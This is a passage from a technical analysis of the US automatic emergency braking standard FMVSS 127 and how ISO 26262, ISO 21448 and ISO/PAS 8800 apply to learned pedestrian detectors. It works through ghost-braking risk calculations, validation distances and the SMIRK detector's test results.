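The Alliance also submitted a simulation in which a car must respond within 0.35 seconds to avoid a pedestrian who was hidden from view. It argued that a human driver behind the car could not react that fast. The gap between the cars gives that driver more time, although a headway of one second is still too short if the car ahead brakes fully to a standstill. NHTSA replied that the simulation shows what could follow a false activation but is not evidence that the rule would make false activations more frequent or more severe.

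The agency had no such evidence either. In its economic analysis, it assumed that false activations will remain as common as in current cars, because it found too little data to estimate a change. NHTSA argues that this hardly affects the case for the rule, since the estimated benefits are 17 to 21 times the costs. At those ratios, additional rear-end crashes would have to cancel out about 94% of the benefits before the costs exceeded them. This is a good argument for requiring AEB, but it does not show that the rate of false activations will stay the same.

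Comparing how often existing cars brake falsely could provide better evidence. In NHTSA's 2023 tests, one model avoided contact in every scenario except three of the five with a braking vehicle ahead, where it hit the target at about 5 km/h or less. If this model brakes falsely no more often than models that did much worse in the tests, the carmakers' objection would be much weaker. NHTSA did not report such a comparison.

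The Alliance and NHTSA also disagree about who should bear the risk. The Alliance considers it unfair to order recalls for false activations that result from trying to meet the standard. It compares them to injuries from early, high-powered airbags, which NHTSA addressed by changing the airbag standard. NHTSA answers that those airbags injured people while working as the standard required, whereas nothing in FMVSS 127 requires a car to brake without cause. That distinction is convincing only if carmakers can improve their detectors enough by the deadline. Otherwise, complying would predictably lead to more false activations.

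### How much harm a low-speed impact does

NHTSA argues against allowing contact at up to 10 km/h, citing injury data. It estimates that a pedestrian hit at up to 5 mph (8 km/h) has a 75% risk of a minor injury, a 4% risk of a moderate one and a 1% risk of a serious one or worse. Allowing low-speed contact would cause an estimated additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, 3 serious injuries and one death a year. This would reduce the monetary benefits of pedestrian AEB by 4.9%.

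These impacts are S1 under ISO 26262 because the chance of a minor injury is well above 10%. In NHTSA's figures for rear-end collisions, the chance of a minor injury is 21.9% at a closing speed of 10 mph (16 km/h), which supports the S1 rating given earlier to ghost braking with a capped speed reduction. NHTSA warns that its low-speed data for these collisions are imprecise.

### The court petition and the proposed delay

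NHTSA rejected most of the requests in November 2024. On 17 January 2025, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, asked a federal appeals court in Washington to review the rule. Its *Petition for Review* (2025) states no grounds. In the same month, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2025) delayed the effective date of the November amendments, which had mostly clarified details of the tests and warnings. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the lawsuit and a regulatory freeze by the Trump administration left carmakers unsure whether, when and in what form the rule would take effect.

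On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline for automatic emergency braking (AEB) from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small-volume manufacturers would have until September 2032. According to NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the proposal would also clarify the permitted tolerances for test speeds and add procedures for checking that AEB detects its own malfunctions. The public has 60 days to comment after publication in the Federal Register. Despite the title of the release, the 2029 deadline remains in force until NHTSA adopts a final rule.

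The proposal reverses NHTSA's judgement about the technology. In 2024, the agency considered 2029 achievable, partly because the share of tested models that avoided a stationary vehicle in every run at 70 km/h had risen from 10% to 56% within one model year. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, now says the technology has progressed less than expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

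NHTSA is also asking for data on false-positive braking and the safety risks of unexpected braking. In 2024 it dismissed carmakers' concerns about both as largely speculative. Carmakers are best placed to supply the data because they can record when their cars brake and whether anything was in the way, but they also have an interest in the outcome.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and opposes any weakening of the requirements. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, points out that 90% of new cars already have some form of AEB and that the original rule gave the industry more than five years to comply.

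The 90% figure is weak evidence that carmakers can meet FMVSS 127, because a car can have AEB that performs far below the standard. Under a voluntary commitment that 20 carmakers made in 2016, AEB only has to slow the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both (IIHS, the insurers' research institute, *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, 2026). To slow from 25 to 15 mph, a car can start full braking as late as a TTC of 0.4 seconds, a third of the 1.2 seconds it needs to avoid a stopped vehicle at 80 km/h. Many current models perform much better than the commitment requires, according to IIHS.

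A delay would still lead to more deaths. The estimate of 362 lives saved a year applies once the whole fleet complies, so a two-year delay would lead to fewer than twice that number of deaths in its first two years. But cars sold without the improved function would remain on the road for many years afterwards.

### Why a pass does not settle a hazard rating

A hazard rating assumes that the failure has happened, while the tests check whether it happens in a few situations. The steel plate test does not measure how badly ghost braking could hurt someone, how often another vehicle is close behind, or whether that vehicle's driver could stop. Passing it is therefore no reason to change the severity, exposure or controllability class.

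The 0.25 g limit applies only during the two tests. A car that passes them can still brake fully for a shadow on the motorway, so the illustrative ASIL C for that event does not change.

FMVSS 127 rules out one way of lowering that grade. If a carmaker limits AEB to removing 9 metres per second of speed, ghost braking on a motorway falls to ASIL A, but in the 80 km/h test the car would hit the stopped vehicle at about 48 km/h. UN Regulation 152 is less restrictive, since a cap of about 12 metres per second could be enough to meet its limits for a stationary vehicle. Under the US standard, carmakers would have to reduce the danger in other ways, for example by making the function confirm the obstacle after half a second of braking.

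The US standard also forbids a switch that lets ordinary drivers turn AEB off, except in cases such as towing. This prevents drivers from giving up the protection after one false activation, but it also means that a driver whose car brakes at the same road sign every morning can't disable AEB before reaching the sign.

To help drivers compensate for missed detections, the car must show a warning when it detects a malfunction or when a blocked sensor degrades its performance. A driver who knows that AEB is impaired can pay more attention, and a carmaker could test how much the warning improves controllability. The warning does not help when the sensors are clean but the network fails to recognise a pedestrian.

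## Why the ratings fit learned perception poorly

Engineers know how to act on an ASIL for a lamp circuit or a brake controller. The rating is much less useful for a neural network because the ASIL scheme is based on assumptions about failure that a learned detector does not meet.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) made this case early by searching the standard for assumptions that machine learning breaks. ISO has since published ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, which address some of the paper's objections.

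### Danger without a fault

ISO 26262 covers deviations from specified behaviour and assumes that the specification is safe. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes. If the item definition doesn't require the car to slow down for bad road surfaces, driving into a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, and no safety requirement follows from it.

A carmaker could try to bring a detector's errors under the standard by writing a stricter specification, such as one that requires the detector to find every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each to within 1 metre. A miss would then be a deviation from the specification. But no current perception system can meet such a requirement every time, as Werling and colleagues point out, and developers following ISO 26262 are expected to resolve every error they find. The carmaker is therefore left with either a specification that doesn't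 count misses as deviations or one that its product cannot consistently meet.

ISO 21448 avoids this problem by covering functional insufficiencies. Examples from Czarnecki and Kuwajima include developers specifying too little braking for a situation and a detector missing obstacles.

A fault and an insufficiency differ only in their cause, which doesn't matter to the driver behind. Severity, exposure and controllability therefore still make sense for learned perception. Problems arise when engineers combine these ratings into an ASIL and use it to choose development methods.

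### Whether stricter development makes errors rarer

A higher ASIL is supposed to make dangerous software faults rarer by requiring more thorough methods. Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in the first edition of ISO 26262, including 34 for individual software units. About 40% of the unit-level techniques do not apply to a trained model. One of them forbids using a variable name for more than one purpose, which prevents confusion in written code but has no meaning for a network. Others need adapting, since reviewers can't walk through a network's weights as they would through a program. Some work unchanged, such as breaking connections in a network to see how well it still performs.

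Even the techniques that apply do little to reduce a detector's error rate, which depends mainly on the sensors, the training data and the network design. Salay and colleagues doubted that better training data alone could make errors rare enough for a high ASIL. They recommended using redundant detectors trained on different data, or restricting the learned component to an envelope of safe behaviour. Voting among several sensors is a similar use of redundancy, and a cap on braking authority is a simple envelope.

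ISO/PAS 8800 provides methods for data and training that ISO 26262 lacked, but according to Werling and colleagues, the current version does not vary its methods with the integrity level. A team whose detector has inherited ASIL D gets the same AI methods as a team with ASIL A, so the level no longer serves its main purpose for the trained model. It still matters for the chip and the ordinary code that runs the network.

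The link between an ASIL and the number of faults is also uncertain for ordinary software. Werling and colleagues write that there is no broadly accepted way to validate software reliability statistically, so the industry relies on practices that worked in past projects. Detector errors are common enough to count, which is a good reason to measure them instead of relying on an ASIL.

### Whether developers can list failures in advance

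*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that ISO 26262 requires evidence for each software component, including a specification of its safety requirements and tests of the finished unit. Salay and colleagues object that a training set replaces the specification and is always incomplete. Nobody can write rules that separate every pedestrian from everything else, but partial rules are possible. For example, if no pedestrian is taller than 9 feet (2.7 metres), the software can discard any taller "pedestrian" as a false positive.

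A detector can miss an object, report one that does not exist, or get an object's class or position wrong. Because these errors are easy to list, Salay and colleagues concluded that existing methods of failure analysis still apply. The circumstances in which the errors occur are much harder to list. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) adds that trained models are often overconfident about inputs that were rare in training. A high confidence score is therefore least reliable in the circumstances that developers did not think of.

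ISO 21448 addresses this by requiring developers to test known dangerous scenarios and look for unknown ones, for instance by driving a test fleet over long distances. It also covers foreseeable misuse, which partly meets another objection from Salay and colleagues, who wanted the definition of a hazard to include driver complacency while the system works as designed.

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska et al. (2026) compared how standards cover five weaknesses of neural networks, including poor generalisation to new inputs and lack of robustness. They found that ISO 26262 covers none of the five, while ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 both cover generalisation and some of the others.

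### Whether failure is independent of the situation

An ASIL combines severity, exposure and controllability without regard to what caused the failure. But a detector's errors depend on the situation, as in the bridge-shadow example, and the same situation may also affect the harm. Long trucks, for example, can be hard to track, and hitting a truck causes different injuries from hitting a car.

This dependence also weakens redundancy. Radar and lidar sometimes have difficulty separating a stationary object from the background, so both may miss the same stopped vehicle. Werling and colleagues note that developers can often prevent a software or hardware fault in one channel from spreading to another. Using different kinds of sensors reduces shared perception errors but often cannot eliminate them.

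### From a grade to an acceptance criterion

ISO 21448 keeps severity and controllability but uses them only to decide whether a hazard needs treatment. If the severity is S0 or the controllability is C0, analysts can drop the hazard. Otherwise they must treat it, whether the severity is S1 or S3. The decision does not depend on exposure or produce an ASIL. ISO 21448 therefore still requires treatment of the mild ghost braking under cruise control that was graded QM earlier.

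The company sets an acceptance criterion instead of a grade. ISO 21448 defines this as a criterion "representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". The company then derives a validation target, a value it uses to argue that the function meets the criterion. For example, the acceptance criterion might limit collisions per kilometre, and the validation target might be the distance test cars have to cover without a false activation.

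The company can justify its criterion by showing that the function reduces risk overall, that it is at least as safe as comparable systems, or that reducing the risk further would not be reasonable.

An example in ISO 21448 limits how often AEB may ghost brake, based on how often human drivers have rear-end collisions. Betschinske and colleagues show how to calculate this limit. They divide the total distance vehicles travel in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, which gives the average distance between collisions. For illustration, if drivers in a country cover 700 billion km a year and have 70,000 rear-end collisions, they average one collision per 10 million km, so the AEB may brake falsely at most once in that distance.

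The company can make the limit stricter with a safety factor. The example also allows a correction for collisions in which the driver ahead had a good reason to brake, since these are a poor benchmark for needless braking. If half of the 70,000 collisions were like this, the limit would become one false activation per 20 million km.

How strict a limit is depends on what the company counts. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* criticises ISO 21448 for leaving "hazardous behaviour" undefined and for applying acceptance criteria sometimes to harm and sometimes to behaviour or hazardous events. A limit of one per 10 million km is strict for false activations, most of which hurt nobody, but would be far too lax for serious injuries.

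### A QM component that still needs treatment

In February 2026, Abbaspour and colleagues argued that a component graded QM can still cause hazards under ISO 21448. In their example, a car is on an ordinary road close to a motorway. The perception software wrongly places it on the motorway and offers hands-off driving. The driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something.

An exposure rating of E2 keeps this event at QM under ISO 26262, but exposure is not a factor in the ISO 21448 decision, so the company still has to assess the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues then require the car to use several kinds of sensor to confirm that it is on a permitted road.

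The argument is sound, but the example doesn't show how large the danger is, because the risk is assumed to exceed the acceptance criterion and is not calculated. By comparison, NHTSA identified no collisions for Tesla's ghost braking under cruise control. Such a hazard needs to be assessed, but the risk may be found acceptable.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires of the AI component

When such a hazard can come from an AI component, developers also apply ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) places the trained model and the AI system as a whole under ISO/PAS 8800, but keeps a preprocessing step without AI under ISO 26262, even if that step is part of the AI system. In an automatic brake, code that corrects lens distortion would stay under ISO 26262, while the network that receives the corrected image would fall under ISO/PAS 8800.

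In the process Abbaspour and colleagues describe, developers derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, the range of inputs the component will receive and its known weaknesses. They then link each safety requirement to requirements on the data. For instance, if the network must not report bridge shadows as obstacles, the data set needs images of these shadows at different times of day. Recording the link lets anyone who later wants to remove those images see why they are there. Developers also analyse the model and the data for weaknesses, test the component alone and in the larger system, and monitor it after release.

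In the hands-off example, which uses illustrative numbers, the software that recognises permitted roads may make at most one false classification in ten hours, and the limit for undesired events is one per million km. At 100 km/h, a car covers 1,000 km in ten hours, so the company has to show that at least 999 of every 1,000 false classifications lead to no undesired event.

ISO/PAS 8800 helps little with that step. Werling and colleagues object that it assumes the company has already broken down the vehicle's acceptance criterion into error rates for the component. They consider this a problem from Level 3 upward, where no driver is supervising.

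### The risk formula

To connect an error rate to injuries, engineers can multiply four terms:

rate of harm = rate of dangerous behaviour × chance that the situation makes it harmful × chance that nobody averts the harm × chance of the given injury.

Werling and colleagues use a formula of this kind and relate its terms to the ISO 26262 ratings. Exposure corresponds to the chance that the situation makes the behaviour harmful, controllability to the chance that nobody averts the harm, and severity to the chance of injury. The rate of dangerous behaviour has no counterpart in a HARA.

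The table applies the formula to ghost braking at the limit of one false activation per 10 million km, for a fleet of one million cars that each travel 15,000 km a year. All the values are assumptions.

| Term | Assumed value | Events left per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of ghost braking | 1 per 10 million km | 1,500 false activations |
| Another vehicle is close behind | 30% | 450 dangerous situations |
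| Its driver fails to avoid a collision | 10% | 45 collisions |
| The collision causes a serious injury | 10% | 4.5 collisions with serious injuries |

The rate of harm is 3 per 10 billion km. If the function braked falsely ten times as often, it would cause 45 such collisions a year, but the ASIL would stay the same. By the same formula, a company that accepts only one such collision a year in this fleet has to limit ghost braking to one event per 45 million km.

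For missed detections, the rate of dangerous behaviour is the number of threatening encounters per hour multiplied by the probability that the function misses one. This corresponds to rating exposure by frequency.

### Where the product breaks down

Multiplying the averages gives the right result only if the terms are independent, but low sun can affect both the camera and the driver behind. Suppose 10% of the distance is driven in low sun. The averages match the previous table, but both terms are worse in low sun.

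| | Low sun | Other conditions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of distance | 10% | 90% | |
| False activations per 10 million km | 5.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Following drivers who fail | 40% | 6.7% | 10% |

Low sun accounts for 55% of the false activations, so the share of followers who fail after a false activation is

0.55 × 40% + 0.45 × 6.7% = 25%.

The true number of collisions is therefore about 112 a year, 2.5 times the 45 calculated from the averages. The injuries may also be worse, because a dazzled driver brakes later and hits the car in front at a higher speed.

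Correlation can also reduce the risk. If a detector triggers braking mainly for sharp shadows on dry roads in good weather, following drivers can see well and have good grip, so multiplying the averages may overestimate the risk.

Werling and colleagues suggest using cautious values for each term, splitting the situation into smaller ones, or modelling the terms jointly. A joint model is the most accurate, but its results may no longer translate directly into severity, exposure and controllability classes.

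### One rating scheme or a separate number

The best argument for a single scheme is that the car has only one braking system and that the same software can contain both programming errors and perception weaknesses. Werling and colleagues found that using two standards duplicates work and can leave gaps where neither team feels responsible. For BMW's Level 3 system, they combined the hazard analyses and the safety concept but used different measures against faults and perception errors. An ASIL also covers software faults for which nobody can measure a meaningful rate.

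The argument for a separate quantitative scheme is that an ASIL gives little indication of how often a detector may fail. In another Level 3 example from Werling and colleagues, a stopped vehicle partly blocks the lane once every 50 hours. To stay within the risk budget, the car may fail to react in at most one of 2 million such encounters. The ISO 26262 classes are S3, E2 and C3, which give only ASIL B, a middle grade that does not indicate such a strict requirement.

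ISO 26262 also rates each hazard separately. Ten hazards that each carry a tolerable risk may together carry too much, but identifying more hazards doesn't raise the ASIL of any of them. If the company sets an acceptance criterion for the whole function, it can divide a fixed amount of risk among the hazards.

An ASIL is crude, but a numerical risk estimate is easier to mistake for a measurement. The chance that nobody averts the harm may come from trials with a dozen drivers, and multiplying it by three other estimates can make the result look more precise than it is.

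Werling and colleagues think that the two standards work together at Levels 0 to 2, as in their lane-keeping example with a steering limiter. Their view is convincing for gentle ghost braking, but much less so when Level 2 assistance misses a stationary object, since 28% of the drivers on the Swedish test track crashed in that situation. If the driver is not a reliable fallback, the perception software has to be nearly as dependable as in a Level 3 car.

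For supervised functions, it is sensible to use one list of hazards with shared severity and controllability ratings. The ASIL would then apply to hardware, ordinary code and limiters, and the acceptance criterion to the detector's errors. Werling and colleagues would go further and link each ASIL to a range of failure rates, as IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, does with its own integrity levels.

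### How far a test fleet has to drive

The validation target for ghost braking follows from the acceptance criterion. If false activations occur independently at a constant rate r per kilometre, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none in n kilometres is e^(−rn). As in the driver trials, the 95% confidence limit is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

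e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln 20 / n, or about 3/n.

To show that a function brakes falsely less than once per 10 million km, a fleet has to drive about 30 million km without a false activation. If the company allows for some false activations, the fleet has to drive farther.

| False activations allowed in the test | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million km |
| 1 | 47 million km |
| 2 | 63 million km |

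One hundred test cars that each drive 100,000 km a year need three years to cover 30 million km. A function that brakes falsely less often than permitted can still fail this test. If it does so once per 20 million km, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing the test without an event. At a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance is 74%.

Some companies may prefer a less demanding calculation. Werling and colleagues estimate a failure rate by adding one to the number of failures and dividing by the time driven, so 2,000 hours without a failure give an estimate of one per 2,000 hours. By the same method, 10 million km without ghost braking would be enough to estimate a rate of one per 10 million km. But this estimate is an average over the plausible rates, and at 95% confidence the true rate could still be three times as high.

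Customers' cars can cover the distance much faster. If 100,000 cars run the software in shadow mode, where it cannot brake, they cover 30 million km in about a week. It is then difficult to establish which activations were false, as Gong and Wang found with the London buses.

The assumption of independent events at a constant rate is also doubtful for a learned detector. In London, a single bus produced a large share of the suspected false activations. A fleet that drives the same roads may pass one harmless bridge thousands of times and never encounter the bridge whose shadow triggers the brake. The 30 million km are good evidence only if their roads, weather and traffic resemble those customers will meet.

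Betschinske and colleagues reviewed proposals for reducing the test-driving distance and found gaps or other substantial shortcomings in all of them. None can fully replace driving on real roads. Developers can reduce the testing required by testing components separately, as in Werling and colleagues' sensor vote, but they then have to show to what extent the sensors fail together.

### What retraining does to the evidence

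The test distance applies only to the model that drove it, so strictly speaking the count starts again at zero after retraining. Salay and colleagues point out that training can produce a different network even from the same data, which makes it hard to reuse earlier safety assessments. Engineers can often show that a change to ordinary code leaves most of the program untouched, but retraining may change every weight in a network. A model that no longer brakes for bridge shadows may then start to brake for road signs.

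Developers can avoid repeating every drive by replaying recordings. Werling and colleagues record the sensor inputs and the true positions of objects so they can run each new software version on the same tests. This works well for finding the moment when a new model would first brake falsely, because until then its decisions would not have changed what was recorded. After that, the recording no longer matches what would have happened, because the car would have slowed down and the traffic behind would have reacted. A new camera or radar also makes the old recordings much less useful.

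If a company keeps only the sensor data from the seconds around each activation of the old model, replaying it through the new model can show whether the new model repeats the old one's mistakes, but not whether it makes new ones elsewhere. To carry over the evidence from 30 million km, the company needs to store the sensor data from the whole distance, which is an enormous amount.

Repeating a test can also make it useless. If developers study the recordings to correct each error, the test becomes part of the training, so Werling and colleagues recommend restricting developers' access to the validation data. Choosing among many versions causes a similar problem. A model exactly at the permitted limit has a 5% chance of passing a 30-million-km test. If a company tried 20 such models on independent tests, the chance of at least one passing by luck would be 64%.

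According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 requires a company to approve a modified AI system again before putting it back into operation. This is particularly important for over-the-air updates, which Molloy and McDermid warn can change a car's behaviour overnight and make it harder for the driver to supervise. What the driver has learned about where the assistance tends to fail may no longer be true after the update.

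A carmaker can gather new evidence at limited risk by releasing an update gradually. It could update ten thousand cars first and wait before updating the rest. If each car travels 15,000 km a year, together they cover 30 million km in about ten weeks. These early customers still bear the risk of new errors, which is a good reason to test the update by replay or in shadow mode beforehand.

Some of the earlier work still applies after retraining. In the risk formula, retraining mainly affects the rate of dangerous behaviour and how that rate depends on the situation. If separate software caps the braking, the largest speed drop is the same with any model. Trials of how following drivers cope with that speed drop, and the injury estimates based on it, then remain valid unless the new model concentrates its errors in situations that the trials left out.

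## Turning the ratings into requirements on a detector

Missed detection and ghost braking lead to opposite safety goals for the same detector, and developers have to turn both into numerical requirements they can test on images.

### One threshold for two safety goals

Raising the confidence threshold reduces ghost braking but makes the detector miss more pedestrians, and lowering it does the reverse. Limiting one error is therefore of little use without also limiting the other.

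The ASILs do not show where to set the detector's threshold, because they do not specify how many false activations are as bad as one missed pedestrian. SMIRK's illustrative grades, ASIL D for ghost braking and ASIL A for a missed pedestrian, seem to favour a high threshold. But if the stricter goal always took priority, the threshold would be so high that the system never braked.

To choose a threshold, developers have to compare the harm from the two errors. Let p be the probability that a pedestrian really is on a collision course, M the chance of a serious injury if the car does not brake for her, and F the chance of one if it brakes for nothing. If braking prevents the injury whenever the pedestrian is real, it is the less harmful choice when

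p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

With the values assumed earlier for following traffic, F is 30% × 10% × 10%, or 0.3%. If half of collisions with a pedestrian cause a serious injury, M depends on how many drivers avoid the collision themselves.

| Drivers who avoid the collision | Class | M | Brake if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | C1 | 0.05% | 86% |
| 99% | C1 | 0.5% | 38% |
| 90% | C2 | 5% | 5.7% |
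| none | C3 | 50% | 0.6% |

The less likely the driver is to cope, the lower the threshold should be. But the controllability classes are too wide to determine its value. Within C1, the best threshold could be anywhere from 38% to almost 100%.

The table also suggests that one fixed threshold is a poor compromise. When a pedestrian is four seconds away, the driver will probably brake, so the function can wait for strong evidence. If the pedestrian is one second away and the driver has not reacted, weak evidence is enough to justify braking. Developers could therefore lower the threshold as the TTC falls, but this works only if the detector's scores are true probabilities. Trained models are often overconfident about unusual inputs. A threshold near 0.6% would also cause many false activations, which customers might not accept even if the calculation is right.

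### Where SMIRK's figures came from

After rating the hazards, Borg and colleagues decided that requirements on the machine-learning component should mitigate both. Four of these requirements limit detection errors.

| Requirement | Origin |
|---|---|
| At least 93% accuracy within 80 m | an example in published guidance |
| At most 7% misses within 50 m | inspired by a 2019 paper by Henriksson and others |
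| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | inspired by the same paper |
| At most one miss in five consecutive images, in 99% of sequences | adapted from a detector for pedestrian crossings |

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. Borg and colleagues took the 93% figure from one of its examples, then confirmed in tests that SMIRK could achieve it. The tests show that the figure is realistic, but not that meeting it would make the system safe enough.

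The five-image rule comes from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020). Their driverless car has a camera that takes 30 images a second. They tolerated an occasional miss because limited computing power may stop the model from finding every object in every image, and because the next component ignores changes that last only one image.

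That reasoning does not apply well to SMIRK, which processes 10 images a second. Five images therefore take half a second instead of a sixth of a second, and at 70 km/h the car travels 1.9 metres for each image it misses. SMIRK can also start braking after a single image, so it does not ignore brief changes. Gauerhof and colleagues left unnecessary stops out of their analysis, so they did not weigh the rule against ghost braking.

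None of the four figures is derived from an ASIL or from a tolerable number of injuries. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does derive a figure from a safety target, for a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment requires the system to miss a sign in fewer than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of 12 images. Pai uses the binomial distribution to calculate that the network may miss the sign in at most 12.4% of images, and sets the requirement at 10%. He estimates that measuring the miss rate precisely enough takes at least 26,393 independent samples.

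Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, but argues that developers may still assume independence when they set the requirement, provided they test the network on realistic sequences. This is only partly convincing. A network that never recognises one sign in ten, and always recognises the others, misses 10% of images, which meets the per-image requirement, but it also misses 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit. Realistic tests would reveal this, but the per-image requirement would not prevent it. Pai also leaves false positives to future work, so his method does not yet address the trade-off between false positives and missed signs.

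### Five images in a row

SMIRK's 7% limit and its five-image rule are hard to reconcile. If each image has a probability q of a miss, independently of the others, the share of sequences with at most one miss is

(1 − q)⁵ + 5q(1 − q)⁴.

A miss rate of 7% gives 95.8%, below the required 99%, which needs a miss rate of about 3.3% or lower. A detector with the highest miss rate that one requirement allows can therefore fail the other.

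In practice, misses tend to occur in consecutive images, because a pedestrian who is hard to recognise in one image usually looks much the same a tenth of a second later. In the extreme case, the detector either finds a pedestrian in all five images or misses her in all five.

| Miss rate per image | Sequences that pass, independent misses | Sequences that pass, misses in complete runs |
|---|---|---|
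| 7% | 95.8% | 93% |
| 3.3% | 99% | 96.7% |
| 1% | 99.9% | 99% |

Failures are much worse when misses come in runs, although the difference in pass rates looks modest. With independent misses at 7%, a failed sequence usually contains two misses, and the detector misses all five images in fewer than 2 in a million sequences. When misses come in complete runs, it misses all five in 7 in 100 sequences.

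Vaicenavicius and colleagues use the same contrast to bound the risk of a collision. To show that a car is safe, they assume the worst case, in which extra images don't help and the chance of missing an object throughout the approach equals the lowest miss rate for any single image. To show that a car is unsafe, they assume that misses are independent and multiply the miss rates. The true risk probably lies between the two bounds, and developers need recordings of whole encounters to find out where.

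### What the tests found

SMIRK's developers chose a confidence threshold of 0.448 because it gave 0.1% false positives per image on their development data. They therefore set the threshold to meet the ghost-braking requirement and accepted the resulting miss rate.

SMIRK's check for unfamiliar images uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs images well when they resemble its training data and badly when they don't, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar object. Comparing whole images did not work, because the background affected the error more than the object did. The final version checks only the area around the detected object, and only when the object is at least 10 metres away, because results at close range were unreliable. Once the check has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter.

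Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 simulated images of a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, cubes and pyramids, none of which had appeared in training.

| Requirement | Detector alone | With rejection check |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% accuracy within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% misses within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false positives per image | 0.21% | 0.015% |
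| At most 1% of sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Neither version meets all four requirements. The detector alone produces too many false positives, and when the check is added, too many sequences fail. Borg and colleagues still concluded that SMIRK met every requirement, because their test allowed 3% of sequences to fail. The written requirement allows only 1%.

Within 80 metres, the check reduced false positives from 330 to 23 but increased misses from 210 to 2,972. All the additional misses were within 50 metres of the car. About 92% of them were of the construction worker, whose miss count rose from 54 to 2,600. The three figures in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so the cause may have been his unfamiliar work clothes. People who work beside traffic need the function at least as much as anyone, and the overall miss rate of 3.2% does not show that most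 of the misses involved one figure.

The misses also came in runs. With the check, there were 3,499 failed sequences, whereas independent misses at the same average rate would have caused about 560. For the detector alone, there were 201 failed sequences, compared with 3 if the misses had been independent.

In 25 simulated drives toward a pedestrian, SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity every time and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two drives, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. SMIRK never braked for a geometric shape in 13 further drives or in 13 slightly altered repeats. But even if all 26 of these drives count as independent, a function that brakes for one shape in ten would have a 6% chance of completing them all without braking.

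The simulation is also much easier than a real street. Each scene contains a single pedestrian or shape in open countryside, with no animals, road signs or bridge shadows that could trigger ghost braking. Borg and colleagues list this lack of variety in negative examples (images of things that are not pedestrians) among their main lessons. They found that the detector could not tell people from simple shapes without training images of cylinders. The detector that Gauerhof and colleagues tested on real street video missed 29% of pedestrians taller than 50 pixels, averaged over a range of false-positive rates. Detectors have improved since 2020, but SMIRK's miss rates don't show what a production car would achieve.

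### From false positives to braking events per hour

A limit of 0.1% false positives per image can be strict or lax, depending on which images the developers count. About 97% of SMIRK's test images show a pedestrian, and the function cannot brake for a ghost when a real pedestrian is in its path. Roughly half of the 330 false positives were boxes that fitted a child too loosely or too tightly to count as correct, and braking would have been right in those cases. The other half, about 165, were boxes around pyramids. Only 5,880 images within 80 metres showed no pedestrian and so could lead to ghost braking. The detector alone made an error in 2.8% of these, 13 times the published rate of 0.21%.

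Converting the limit into braking events also requires knowing how often the radar triggers the detector, and Borg and colleagues give no hourly figure. Suppose that at 70 km/h the radar detects 30 harmless objects an hour, such as signs on bends and parked cars, with a TTC below four seconds, and that each stays in that range for two seconds. At 10 images a second, the detector then processes 600 images an hour, and an error rate of 0.1% gives 0.6 false positives an hour.

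If one false positive is enough to trigger the brake, the car brakes unnecessarily about every 120 km. A detector that ran continuously would examine 36,000 images an hour and produce 36 false positives. Even with the radar limiting when the detector runs, the rate of unnecessary braking is far above the illustrative limit of one false activation per 10 million km.

Requiring three positive images in a row helps enormously if the errors are independent, and not at all if they persist.

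| How errors occur | Brake after one image | Brake after three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each image | once per 120 km | once per 130 million km |
| Throughout the encounter with an object | once per 2,300 km | once per 2,300 km |

When one image is enough to trigger braking, persistent errors cause fewer braking events, because 20 false positives for the same object lead to one event instead of several. But each event lasts longer, and the car loses more speed.

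Developers can also work backwards from the limit of one false braking in 10 million km. A car that meets 30 harmless objects an hour meets about 4.3 million over that distance, so the function may brake for only one in 4.3 million. This requirement is more useful than a percentage of images because it is based on encounters, which are what the driver behind experiences. But it is far harder to test, and it changes with the radar, the roads and the speed.

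### Agreement between sensors

A second sensor helps with persistent errors if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose a camera misses 3% of pedestrians and a radar misses 2%, each reports 1% of harmless objects as dangerous, and their errors are independent.

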